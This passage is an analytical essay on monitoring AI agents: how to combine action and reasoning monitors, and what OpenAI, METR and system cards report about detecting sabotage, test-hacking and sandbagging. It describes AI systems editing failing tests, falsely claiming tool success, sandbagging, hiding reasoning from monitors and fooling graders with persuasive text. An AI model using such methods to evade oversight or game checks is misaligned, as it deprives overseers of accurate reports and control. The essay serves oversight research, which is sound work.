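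The exact weights matter little here, since the equal average loses only about one point. The either rule does badly because false alarms from both monitors count, so each monitor needs a higher threshold. If the developers left both thresholds at 2.33, the either rule would catch 50% of sabotage, but with a 2% false positive rate. The reasoning score alone would catch 48% at that rate, so nearly all of the apparent benefit comes from accepting more false alarms.

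This ranking depends on the assumption that sabotage tends to raise both scores. If instead half of the sabotage runs raised only the action score, by 4, and the other half raised only the reasoning score, also by 4, the either rule would catch 92% of them at the same 1% false positive rate, the equal average 69% and the both rule 10%. So developers who expect some sabotage to be visible only in the actions and some only in the reasoning have a good reason to prefer the either rule.

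### When the two monitors make the same mistakes

Errors may overlap for several reasons. Both monitors may run on the same model and have the same blind spots, or an unusual but legitimate task may look suspicious in both records. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of the two scores, and assume that it is the same in bad and innocent runs. If sabotage raises the scores by a and b, the best weighted sum separates the two groups by D standard deviations, where

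D² = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)

With a = 1.5 and b = 2.0, the results at a 1% false positive rate are:

| Error correlation | Best weights, actions : reasoning | Sabotage caught |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 46 : 54 | 74% |
| 0 | 43 : 57 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 29 : 71 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 0 : 100 | 37% |

How much a second record improves detection depends on how correlated its errors are with those of the first, as well as on how well it detects sabotage alone. At a correlation of 0.5, adding the action score raises detection by only three percentage points over reasoning alone. At 0.75 it adds nothing, although it catches a fifth of the sabotage by itself. At −0.3, one score tends to be too high when the other is too low, so the errors partly cancel and detection doubles.

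Misjudging the correlation mainly affects the false alarms. Suppose developers set the weights and threshold assuming independence, but the true correlation is 0.5. The merged score still ranks runs almost as well as the best possible merged score would. However, the merged scores of innocent runs vary more than expected, so the false positive rate is 2.8% instead of 1%, which adds about 1,800 false alarms in 100,000 runs. Developers can avoid this by setting the threshold using the merged scores of real innocent runs, which are plentiful.

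Correlation can help or hurt the either and both rules, depending on whether it occurs among positive or negative cases. Fanshawe and colleagues explain that the either rule catches more when the tests are negatively correlated among true cases, and raises fewer false alarms when they are positively correlated among healthy people. The reverse is true for the both rule. The two monitors that each flag 1% of innocent runs produced about 10 false alarms under the both rule only because they were independent. If they had flagged exactly the same innocent runs, the rule would have produced 999.

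If two monitors' detections are positively correlated among bad runs, the second monitor catches a smaller share of the bad runs that the first missed than of bad runs overall. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern in medicine, where a positively dependent second test is less sensitive among patients whom the first test missed. For example, an action-only monitor may miss a subtle backdoor, and a reasoning-only monitor may then miss it too because the agent hardly needed to think about it.

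*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested whether developers should look for monitors that disagree. It used 24 open models as monitors to judge 1,375 Python programs, 172 of which had a deliberate backdoor. All the monitors read code and none read reasoning, so the results concern overlapping errors in general. Jha scored each monitor by how well it ranked programs at false positive rates up to 10%, on a scale where random ranking gets 0.05.

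Better monitors agreed with each other more. On the backdoored programs, the average correlation between two monitors' scores was about 0.18 among weak monitors and 0.58 among competent ones from different model families. Jha attributes this to competent monitors finding the same real backdoors, while weak ones make different mistakes. Choosing monitors that disagree therefore tends to select bad ones. A panel of three chosen purely for low agreement scored 0.068 on a new set of attacks, barely better than chance. The best single monitor scored 0.733, and the best three-monitor panel from Jha's selection method scored 0.723.

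Jha also split agreement between monitors into a part due to some backdoors being easier for all monitors to detect and a remainder due to shared error. The first part was associated with smaller gains from combining two monitors (a rank correlation of −0.25) and the remainder with larger gains (+0.26), so total agreement was almost uncorrelated with the gains (+0.05). The positive correlation for shared error is the opposite of what the normal model would suggest. But Jha measured gains against the better monitor in each pair, so the monitors' skill also affects these correlations, and Jha does not infer a cause from either one. Selecting panels on shared error alone did not help.

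An average of monitor scores can detect less sabotage than the best score alone. In the two-score example, detection falls from 37% to 18% if the developers average the reasoning score equally with an independent score unrelated to sabotage. With independent errors, an equal average improves on the reasoning score only if sabotage raises the other score by more than 0.83. Fitted weights avoid this problem by giving a useless monitor no influence, if there are enough labelled runs to fit them.

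Jha's preprint covers one kind of task and no monitor larger than 32 billion parameters. Its monitors also all saw the same view of each program, and monitors that read different text may have more distinct errors. An observation in *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's paper on its evaluation suite, makes this plausible. While monitoring the training of OpenAI's most advanced models, Guan, Wang and colleagues found a few cases in which text in the agent's final response fooled their monitors. The text seemed designed to persuade the model that graded the agent's work. A reasoning-only monitor does not receive the final response, so that text could not have fooled it directly. Guan and colleagues suggest studying how anti-correlated monitors with different views are, and possibly combining them. Their evidence is anecdotal and includes no estimate of the correlation, so it does not show which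 row of the table above applies to real agents.

### Separate scores or a joint reading

*The Role of Unimodal Feedback Pathways in Gender Perception*, a study of how people combine voices and faces, distinguishes two basic approaches. In "weak fusion", separate modules process each cue before a rule merges the results, while in "strong fusion" the cues can interact at any stage. Monitoring reasoning and actions separately and then merging the two monitors' outputs by a rule is weak fusion, and using one monitor that reads the full transcript is strong fusion.

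When the reasoning and the actions are scored separately, a persuasive rationalisation in the reasoning can't change the action score. In the delivery-date run, an action-only monitor scores the three failed repairs and the later changes to exactly the two tests that were failing, without receiving the agent's excuse that the expected dates look outdated.

The merging rule determines how much of that protection remains. If the excuse leads the reasoning monitor to give a low score, the either rule still flags the run as long as the action score is high enough. With a weighted average, the low score reduces the total and may clear the run. Under the both rule, one convincing excuse in the reasoning is enough to clear it.

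Action transcripts also contain persuasive text, since the agent writes the final answer and any comments in its code. Jha removed all comments from the programs before the monitors read them, because the comments often named the backdoor. A developer could remove comments and final messages so that an action monitor doesn't see the agent's excuses, but the monitor would also miss any admissions in that text.

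The main drawback of separate scoring is that neither monitor can compare what the agent planned with what it did. Suppose an agent has to find out which of two database copies is outdated and delete it. In honest runs, the outdated copy is A half of the time and B the other half. In bad runs, the agent concludes in its reasoning that one copy is outdated and then deletes the other. If the tool responses don't show which copy is current, the action monitor sees only an ordinary deletion, and the reasoning monitor sees only a sensible conclusion. Each record is equally common in honest and bad runs, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so does their product. No weights or thresholds applied to the two scores can distinguish honest runs from bad ones. A monitor that reads both records can detect the contradiction, whether it came from sabotage or a mistake.

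In principle, a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions together can do at least as well as any rule that merges separate scores for each, because a perfect reader could work out the two scores and merge them itself. A real monitor may not weigh the evidence that well, because it has to judge, without explicit weights, how much the reasoning adds to what the actions have already shown. *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments* describes an experiment in which people made a comparable adjustment fairly well. They judged the source of pairs of stars on a screen and allowed for the correlation within each pair, though they slightly misjudged its size. This result does not show that a language model makes the same adjustment when it reads an agent's transcript.

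A developer could run the separate monitors on every run and request a joint reading only when their scores differ sharply. This takes little more than two calls per run. It would catch the rationalised test edit if the action score was high, but it would miss the database deletion, where both scores are low. To cover both cases, the developer could give every run to both a full-transcript monitor and an action-only monitor, which also takes two calls per run. The joint reading could reveal contradictions between the agent's plan and its actions, and excuses in the reasoning would not affect the action score. Because both monitors would read the same actions, their errors would probably overlap, so the developer would need to fit the weights jointly and check the false positive rate on the combined score.

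## OpenAI's comparison of three monitor views

The most extensive comparison of the three views is OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, released in December 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It tested monitors that saw only the agent's actions, only its reasoning, or the full transcript, all on the same suite of 13 evaluations. The suite contains 24 environments, each with its own tasks and grading. The agents included OpenAI's reasoning models and three outside models whose full reasoning the researchers could read: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek R1.

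Only some of the environments give the agent tools. In the others the agent answers a question, so an action-only monitor can read only the answer. OpenAI groups the environments by topic. One group covers misalignment, such as lying and cheating, and the others cover sycophancy, bias and neutral tasks in which the agent does nothing wrong. An average over the whole suite therefore covers much more than sabotage and reward hacking.

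### What each kind of test can show

The suite's intervention, process and outcome-property tests differ in how much the agent's output reveals about the property that the monitor has to find.

| Kind of test | Example | What the monitor looks for | Does the output settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A multiple-choice question with a hint added | Whether the hint influenced the answer | No, because the same answer can come with or without the hint's help |
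| Process | A competition mathematics problem | Which steps the agent used | Rarely, because the output may be one number |
| Outcome-property | A coding task with impossible tests | Whether the agent cheated | Yes, for a reader who understands the code |

In an intervention test, the researchers might add a line saying that a professor favours answer B. Suppose that the agent chooses B in 20% of runs without the line and 50% of runs with it. Some of the B answers would have come anyway, and nobody can tell which ones, so individual runs have no reliable label. But the hint must account for at least 30 of every 50 B answers, or 60%. If p₀ and p₁ are the shares of B answers without and with the hint, this minimum is

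R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The monitor's true positive rate is 100% if it attributes at least 60% of the B answers to the hint. If it attributes only 45% of them, the rate is 45/60, or 75%. Flags on runs whose answers show no influence from the hint count as false alarms.

Weak hints make this score unreliable. If a hint raises the share of B answers from 40% to 42%, R is under 5%, and a monitor that flags one B answer in 21 gets a perfect score. A hint with no effect will also seem to raise the share about half the time by chance, so a monitor that correctly finds no influence will then appear to have missed some.

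The December paper kept every question with a positive measured effect. Guan and colleagues later corrected this by randomly splitting the 30 runs with the hint and the 30 without it. They kept a question only if its effect, measured on 18 runs of each kind, exceeded 1.96 standard errors. They then calculated the score from the remaining 12 of each. By the usual formula, a rise from 4 B answers in 18 runs to 9 is too small, while a rise to 10 is enough. The corrected scores are more trustworthy, but they leave out influences too weak to pass this check.

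Some of the process tests use problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. A monitor can't tell from an answer such as 204 how the agent reached it. The tests count only correct answers, because a wrong answer doesn't show which path the agent attempted. They can therefore measure how often a monitor finds the path, but not how often it raises a false alarm.

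In outcome-property tests, the output determines the property, so by the theory discussed earlier, seeing the reasoning can help only because the monitor reads the actions imperfectly. In the other two kinds of test, the reasoning can contain evidence that the output lacks, so a monitor that sees only the actions may be unable to match one that sees the reasoning.

### Sabotage and test-hacking environments

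The suite's agentic misalignment group has three environments: Sabotage, SHADE-Arena and Anti-Scheming. As Anthropic describes it, SHADE-Arena resembles METR's test with hidden side tasks, except that all the side tasks are harmful. In Anthropic's experiments, a suspicion score of 80 or more out of 100 counted as detection. An agent's sabotage attempt succeeded only if the agent completed both the main task and the side task with a suspicion score below 80.

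The ground truth is clear if the agent completes the side task or never attempts it, but ambiguous if the agent tries and fails. Suppose an agent writes that it will copy a password file, runs the wrong command and gives up. A monitor that flags the run correctly detects an attempt, but the flag counts as a false alarm if the label depends on completed sabotage. Labelling attempts as sabotage would require judging the agent's intent, often from the same text that the monitor reads. This ambiguity probably lowers the scores of reasoning monitors more than those of action-only monitors, because a plan that failed may appear only in the reasoning.

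The Anti-Scheming environment had a related problem. When OpenAI staff read runs on which the monitor and the answer grader disagreed, they found that the monitor often flagged broadly suspicious behaviour, while the grader checked only for a narrower failure. In other runs, the agent attempted misconduct and then admitted it, which the grader counted as bad but the monitor could let pass. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) attributes much of an apparent fall in monitorability to this mismatch, and OpenAI has dropped the environment until it can fix the grading.

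The main test-hacking environment uses impossible coding tasks of the kind described earlier, with limits on running time or code length. The researchers set the limits by shrinking a reference solution's running time or length by a fixed factor. A reference solution written to be readable may be much longer than necessary, so a capable agent might meet the supposedly impossible limit without cheating. An agent given an absurdly strict limit, such as 20 characters for a program, could reasonably suspect a typo and edit the test for that reason. One variant of the task explicitly forbids editing the tests, which makes the test-hacking label easier to defend.

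### Results by view

With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, the action-only view had a middling average score, the reasoning-only view scored well above it, and the full transcript generally did best. OpenAI reports that monitoring the reasoning was substantially more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs alone in almost every setting. The GPT-5.4 card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) repeat the comparison on newer agents and again find that the reasoning-only view and the full transcript are both substantially more informative than actions alone. The later comparisons use the same monitor and most of the same tests, so they extend the result to more agents but don't check it independently.

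*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) gives the suite's average as roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on g-mean², the product of the true positive and true negative rates. A score of 0.75 could mean that a monitor catches 87% of bad runs and wrongly flags 13% of innocent ones. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs with 100 cases of sabotage, such a monitor would catch 87 and raise about 13,400 false alarms. The researchers did not calibrate their monitors on ordinary traffic, so the suite doesn't show how many bad runs each view would catch if the developer could tolerate only a few hundred false alarms. The ranking of the views could change under that limit, because g-mean² doesn't show the balance between misses and false alarms.

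The average also doesn't reliably show how a model scores on sabotage and hacking. GPT-5.4 Thinking had a somewhat lower average reasoning-only score than GPT-5 Thinking, but its scores on Sabotage and SHADE-Arena were nearly the same, and its score on impossible tasks was higher.

Part of the average gap between views probably comes from question-answering tests in which an action-only monitor sees a single letter or number. A developer deciding whether to pay for access to a coding agent's reasoning needs to know the gap for tool-using agents, whose actions give the monitor much more information. OpenAI's statement that reasoning helps in "almost every setting" suggests that it usually helps with these agents too.

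Testing an action-only monitor alongside the others is still one of the suite's strengths, because it helps show whether access to the reasoning improves detection. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to detect when a misleading claim from an authority had changed a model's answer, and it was right in all 22 cases. But a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the experiment gave no evidence that the reasoning had helped.

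### Where reasoning helps less

The Flaky-tools environment tests whether an agent admits that a tool has failed. Some of its tasks use CharXiv, a collection of questions about charts in scientific papers. The agent can misbehave simply by claiming success in its final answer. That takes no planning, and the reasoning may never mention the failure. The researchers found true misses here, which are runs where the agent misbehaved and its reasoning gave the monitor too little evidence to detect it.

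Flaky-tools fits the distinction that Bürger and colleagues draw between elaborate misbehaviour, which an agent has to work out in text, and simple misbehaviour, which it does not. The tool's error message next to the agent's claim is better evidence than the agent's reasoning, because a monitor that receives both can detect the contradiction even if the agent never reasoned about it. For this kind of dishonesty, giving the monitor complete tool responses may be more useful than giving it more of the agent's reasoning.

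Scruples, an environment designed to test whether reasoning about sycophancy is monitorable, also produced very low scores. Experiments by Duzan and Stickland suggest a possible reason. They compared two ways of influencing a model with the same irrelevant detail. In the implicit version, a user choosing a flight might mention in passing that one airline has been criticised for its labour practices. In the explicit version, the user tells the model to act on the detail and hide that it did so. A monitor based on GPT-5, which had been given the detail to look for, then read the model's reasoning.

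| Task | Detected, explicit version | Detected, implicit version | g-mean², implicit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices between two options | 62% | 16% | 0.16 |
| Ratings of essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 0.49 |
| Choice of a coding library | 94% | 93% | 0.81 |

The detection rates cover only cases in which the detail changed the model's behaviour. In a fourth task, the correct answers to the example questions were all in the same position, and the models tended to choose that position on the next question. For six of the seven models, the monitor caught an average of only 5% of the answers that this pattern had changed. The task's implicit g-mean² was 0.18.

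OpenAI's suite contains both kinds of influence, but on different tasks, so its average depends partly on the mix. The influence in SHADE-Arena is explicit because the agent receives its harmful side task as an instruction. An agent that reasons about how to follow an instruction will often mention it, and Duzan and Stickland found this even when the instruction included a demand for secrecy. An agent that sabotaged work because of its own aims would have no such instruction to mention. High scores on instructed sabotage may therefore overstate how well a reasoning monitor would detect uninstructed sabotage, although Duzan and Stickland tested only benign influences.

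Ordinary instructions from a developer can lower detection further. For the everyday choices, Duzan and Stickland added a system prompt telling the model to focus on practical factors such as price and timing. The irrelevant details changed the models' choices almost as often as before, but the monitor's detection rate fell from 16% to 5%. An action-only monitor would probably have missed these cases too, since a booking with one airline looks much like a booking with another.

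The benefit of seeing the reasoning also depends on the agent. In OpenAI's comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored relatively high when the monitor saw only its actions and lowest of the models when the monitor saw only its reasoning. This may be because Claude explained more of its conduct in its visible messages, as some older models did in METR's tests. A developer who switches agents cannot assume that seeing the reasoning will help the monitor as much as before.

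A full-transcript monitor also reads the kind of persuasive final-answer text that sometimes misled OpenAI's monitors during training. Those incidents happened outside the suite, so they are a reason for caution about the full transcript's lead but don't overturn it.

### How the agent's reasoning length affects detection

Agents that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. The researchers could make the same agent reason for longer or shorter by changing its reasoning effort setting. Comparing effort settings on the same tasks makes it less likely that differences between models or tasks explain the pattern. Longer reasoning gives an agent more chances to write down the step the monitor needs, but it won't necessarily help with misbehaviour that takes no thought, like the false claims in Flaky-tools.

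Model size complicates the effect because a larger model performs more computation for each word it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning internally. The researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute, the computation used for their initial training on text, ranged over two orders of magnitude. They then trained every model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. They ran each model at several reasoning efforts and used a full-transcript monitor to compare the monitorability of models with similar capability. They measured capability as the average pass rate on three standard tests, GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and CodeForces.

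OpenAI found that a smaller model at high reasoning effort could roughly match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation to answer, and it may be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls this tradeoff the monitorability tax. A company might accept it for an agent that can change production systems but not for one that drafts emails.

The evidence for this trade-off is limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's results noticeably departed from the pattern of the others, perhaps because of random variation between training runs. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so a smaller model that matches a larger one on competition mathematics may not match it on unfamiliar work. In that case, the tax would be higher than these results suggest.

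### How the monitor's thinking time affects detection

The researchers also varied the monitor while keeping GPT-5 Thinking as the agent. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and reasoning models monitored better when they had more time to think. This matters for AI control because if a weak but trusted monitor does better by thinking for longer, a developer can improve detection somewhat without trusting a more capable model.

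With o4-mini as the agent, OpenAI compared the three views at several levels of monitor effort. Thinking for longer raised a monitor's score more when it could see the agent's reasoning, so its advantage over an action-only monitor grew with effort.

This result is somewhat surprising for tests in which the output contains enough evidence to answer the monitor's question, because a monitor with more time should find more of that evidence in the actions and need the reasoning less. Tests in which the output doesn't contain enough evidence may have contributed to the result. A monitor can't tell from a one-letter answer whether a hint produced it, however long it examines the answer, but rereading a long reasoning trace may reveal more.

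For a fixed monitoring budget, the finding favours showing the monitor the agent's reasoning before giving it more time to think. However, this comparison covers only one agent, o4-mini, and every monitor in the paper was an OpenAI model. OpenAI's monitors may be unusually good at reading the reasoning of OpenAI's agents, because the two were probably trained in similar ways.

Wang and colleagues provide a partial check with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from another developer, as the monitor. On one of their eight tasks they also tried two OpenAI models, and all three monitors agreed in over 90% of cases. Their agents were small models that pass the text through the same layers several times before producing each word. On three tasks, additional passes hardly changed the reasoning-only scores but significantly lowered the action-only scores, so the two records do not always become harder to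 read together. On three other tasks, in which the agents had instructions not to reveal a cue, the reasoning-only and full-transcript scores both fell. Seeing the answer as well as the reasoning did not prevent the decline. (The paper describes its action-only monitor as seeing the reasoning too, apparently by mistake, which makes the action-only figures less certain.)

Monitors that agree on whether a model used a cue may still judge harder questions poorly. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade security analyses written by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict matched the human label in 42% of 59 cases, while calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. A second human expert given the same material agreed moderately well with the original labels, so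 the cases were not too ambiguous to judge.

In one case, the jury accepted a claim that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language, could make a program write past the end of its memory. The claim was wrong because every function involved stops at the same null character. The jury had the full transcript but failed to check the technical argument in it. Judging whether an analysis is correct is a different task from noticing that an agent edited its tests, but a monitor would need much the same skill to catch sabotage hidden in a plausible technical change. Li and colleagues suggest that domain experts or monitors with software tools might do better in such cases than the jury they tested.

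## Measurements by METR and in developers' system cards

The results in OpenAI's paper come from its own tests and monitors. METR's prototype test with hidden side tasks, published in January 2026 as SHUSHCAST, provides an outside check, although OpenAI supplied reasoning traces for it. The test combines six main tasks with nine side tasks. The shortest main task, looking up a vote count on Wikipedia, takes a person about two minutes, and the longest, a machine-learning exercise, takes hours. The side tasks take from about ten seconds to two hours. METR's 5% false positive rate applies whether or not the monitor sees the reasoning.

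### Catch rates against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

When the agent was GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, monitors caught an average of 52% of completed side tasks without access to its reasoning and 80% with access. These catch rates correspond to roughly 0.49 and 0.76 on OpenAI's g-mean² scale. The average gives weak and strong monitors equal weight, so a developer with a strong monitor might see a different gain.

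The correct figure for this gain is about 28 percentage points, which METR's post gives in its results. The post's summary still says "over 50 percentage points", which matches the earlier catch rates of 30% and 88%. According to the correction notes, METR replaced those rates in July 2026.

Reading the reasoning raised the average catch rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 only from 72% to 78%. METR suggests two possible reasons: the monitors had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, and they could already catch Claude from its actions alone in most runs, which left less room for improvement. The second reason may not fully explain the small gain. Reading the reasoning eliminated 58% of the misses against GPT-5 but only 21% of those against Claude. If Claude's summaries had eliminated the same share of misses as GPT-5's full traces, the catch rate against Claude would have risen to about 88%.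 However, the two agents' runs differ, and the Claude runs that monitors missed may have been unusually hard to judge. Giving the same monitors Claude's full traces would show how much the summaries matter.

Outside monitors sometimes have even less to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that UK AISI expected from OpenAI's public interface were missing.

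### What METR's monitors missed

METR found that GPT-5, used as the monitor, caught nearly every successful run of the longer and more obvious side tasks, such as running a tool that searches a computer for vulnerabilities. It mostly missed runs in which the agent did the side task in its reasoning and then only had to write a short answer to a file. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could reliably catch these from the agent's actions. The 28-point gain therefore depends partly on how many such tasks the test contains. METR plans to test them separately from tasks that aim to change the agent's environment.

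Other misses were errors of judgement. Monitors commonly identified unrelated work but did not rate it suspicious enough to flag. For example, GPT-4o identified an agent's use of the vulnerability tool but classified it as possibly part of the agent's main task of getting a secret out of another model. Showing the monitor more text would not necessarily correct these errors.

More capable monitors caught more side tasks, and more capable agents completed more of them without being caught. METR measures capability by time horizon, which is based on how long a task takes a person. When monitors could not see the reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's helped predict how often a side task went undetected. METR has less data on agents with visible reasoning, and the pattern is less clear.

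The prototype's small size makes all these rates uncertain. With 120 innocent runs, a threshold that flags 5% of them depends on only about six runs, and in the worst cases the uncertainty range for a single pairing of agent and monitor is about 50 percentage points wide. For the runs with visible reasoning, METR could use only main tasks that were already public, and at OpenAI's request only OpenAI's models monitored those by GPT-5. METR also did not train the agents for the test or try to get them to conceal anything in their reasoning. Most of them behaved conspicuously, so an agent with practice could be much harder to catch under either view.

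### Comparisons in system cards

Developers describe a new model's safety tests in its system card. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) audits what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about five aspects of reasoning monitoring. It rates only uplift, the gain from reading the reasoning, as fully disclosed by all three, and identifies the GPT-5.4 Thinking card as the first to include uplift in a standard model release. Guan and colleagues have since added results to OpenAI's cards for older models, including o3 and GPT-5. They also commit OpenAI to reporting monitorability for future frontier reasoning models as long as it remains an important part of the company's safety strategy.

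The table gives METR's results alongside those in the cards. The entries for Google DeepMind and Anthropic follow Davies and Bearman's account.

| Agent and tester | Tasks | Views | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, METR | Hidden side tasks | Actions; actions with reasoning | Catch rate at 5% false positives | 52%; 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR | Hidden side tasks | Actions; actions with summarised reasoning | Catch rate at 5% false positives | 72%; 78% |
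| GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI | 13 evaluations | All three | g-mean² | Reasoning-only and full-transcript substantially better than action-only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | Revised suite with three new environments | All three | g-mean² | Same pattern; reasoning-only average similar to GPT-5.5's |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Further revised suite | All three | g-mean² | Same pattern; reasoning-only and full-transcript below GPT-5.6 Sol, action-only above it |
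| Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind | Include LinuxArena, an internal codebase and honeypots | All three | Monitoring effectiveness | Monitorability "more challenging compared to past models" |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1; Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | SHADE-Arena | With and without reasoning | Stealth evaluation | Comparison published; Davies and Bearman quote no scores |

LinuxArena tests agents in live production software environments. Honeypots are planted targets that tempt an agent to misbehave. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind still describes Argon's reasoning as legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation.

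The rows can't be used to rank the models. METR's catch rates and OpenAI's g-mean² account for false alarms differently. Results on a stealth test like SHADE-Arena also depend on whether the agent is capable enough to complete the harmful task. Davies and Bearman add that developers use different tasks, test conditions and metrics, and that outsiders can't easily repeat tests that rely on private evaluations.

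Even OpenAI's rows are not a time series, because OpenAI changed both the monitor and the tasks between cards. GPT-5 Thinking monitored GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 Sol monitored Astra. Comparisons within one card, where two agents face the same tasks and monitor, are more reliable.

The GPT-5.6 card shows why a reasoning-only score can fall even when the full record contains the evidence. In Flaky-tools, where the agent should admit that a tool has failed, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol often planned to disclose the failure or treated it as temporary. The dishonest claim became clear only in the final answer, which a reasoning-only monitor does not see. The same monitor did much better on a new test of whether a coding agent damages a user's unsaved changes, because Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did.

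Another new test in that card looks for false promises to keep working after the conversation ends. Sol made such promises so rarely that each of its scores rested on two to five bad runs, and OpenAI considers the apparent decline highly uncertain.

The news site Forkast reported that UK AISI found action-only monitors significantly less reliable than reasoning-based ones for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives some outside support for the overall pattern. According to that report, Sol often played down or left out its cheating in summaries for the user while calling it cheating in its reasoning.

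### The decrease in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in the chain-of-thought monitorability of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Some earlier apparent declines were caused by flaws in the tests. In one case, Guan and colleagues found that a monitor seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging late in a training run because the model had almost stopped sandbagging, and most of the remaining "bad" runs were noise. From about step 600, their corrected method yields too few valid cases to give a score.

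The Astra result is harder to dismiss because OpenAI's staff found a cause in the reasoning itself. Astra writes shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs, and more often writes almost nothing. When the two models' reasoning is equally long, Astra's reasoning-only score is lower than Sol's at most lengths, though the gap narrows as the reasoning gets longer. For longer reasoning, the gap largely closes on SHADE-Arena and the impossible coding tasks, but it remains on the test of destructive actions and on one where a patient's own opinion may influence a medical answer.

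Comparing reasoning of equal length helps to explain the decline, but users choose an effort setting rather than a length. A comparison at the same effort setting is therefore more relevant to a company replacing Sol with Astra at that setting. At medium effort, Astra's reasoning is much shorter than Sol's, and OpenAI found that Astra scored lower in almost every environment.

The action-only score rose partly because of a real improvement, as Astra's final answers on two question-answering tests more often acknowledged the hint or opinion that had influenced them. On SHADE-Arena, Astra leaked the same confidential figures as Sol but hid them less well, so the monitor caught it more often. OpenAI does not take this to mean that Astra tried less hard to hide them.

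OpenAI discounts the rise on two other tests, attributing it to the monitor misreading Sol's reasoning. This explanation is puzzling because an action-only monitor should not have received that reasoning.

The full-transcript monitor scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths, even though Astra's actions were easier to judge. Its advantage over an action-only monitor must therefore have shrunk. Reasoning still helped with Astra, since both views that included it did substantially better on average than actions alone.

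OpenAI justified the release partly by saying that Astra behaves better than Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of its coding agent and had a monitor grade the final turn of each. The monitor raised 73 flags of severity 3 or higher for Sol and 34 for Astra, a fall of 53%. But a monitor that misses more misbehaviour also raises fewer flags. If, ignoring false alarms, it caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 60% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 57 for Astra, a fall of 38%. Weaker detection could explain the whole difference only if the monitor's catch rate for Astra was less than half its rate for Sol. Astra also did better in OpenAI's other alignment tests, so better behaviour probably accounts for at least part of the fall.

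### Sabotage and sandbagging on instruction

OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave and avoid detection. In one test, the agent worked on a normal coding task in OpenAI's codebase, with reconstructed versions of the company's services, and also had a harmful side task such as disabling monitoring. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed Astra's sabotage much more often than Sol's. Monitors that could see the actions did significantly better, and one that read the full transcript missed almost nothing.

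Monitoring reasoning alone and monitoring actions alone rank in the opposite order in OpenAI's main suite, probably because sabotage of this kind has to change something in the environment, while many of the suite's tasks end in a short answer.

The full-transcript monitor's near-perfect result also reflects OpenAI's decision to design it to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. Anyone running it on ordinary traffic would have to review those alarms. OpenAI's production system assigns each alert a priority, and only alerts with the highest priority page the security team. Alerts about Astra's sabotage sometimes received a lower priority, so detection did not always lead to an urgent response.

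In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted server. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack when the instructions did not mention monitoring. It caught substantially fewer when Astra was told only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, because Astra then wrote much less. A monitor that read the full transcript still caught every successful attack.

A monitor's detection rate applies only to the traffic it reads. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI said its monitoring of agents' reasoning would likely have caught the activity if it had been running. This is OpenAI's own judgement, and it does not establish that a monitor would have needed the reasoning to catch it. OpenAI now monitors the full transcripts of all of Astra's tool-using work.

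Sandbagging was much harder to detect than sabotage. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, an instruction to underperform lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then tested a reasoning-only monitor built to detect sandbagging. When the models were instructed to evade it, the monitor caught nearly 100% of the questions that Sol had sandbagged but under 11% of Astra's.

The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor read the full transcript and caught almost none of the WMDP cases for either model. The specialised monitor had found the evidence in Sol's reasoning, so the production monitor missed evidence that was in the transcript. For Astra, most of the evidence was probably missing. On an internal coding benchmark, the production monitor caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging, and only 2.1% when Astra had instructions to evade detection.

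When OpenAI gave Astra mathematical side tasks that it needs 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output to solve (a token is a word or part of a word), a monitor that read the full transcript always detected the extra work. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably cannot hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that take less reasoning, but calls for ways to audit alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

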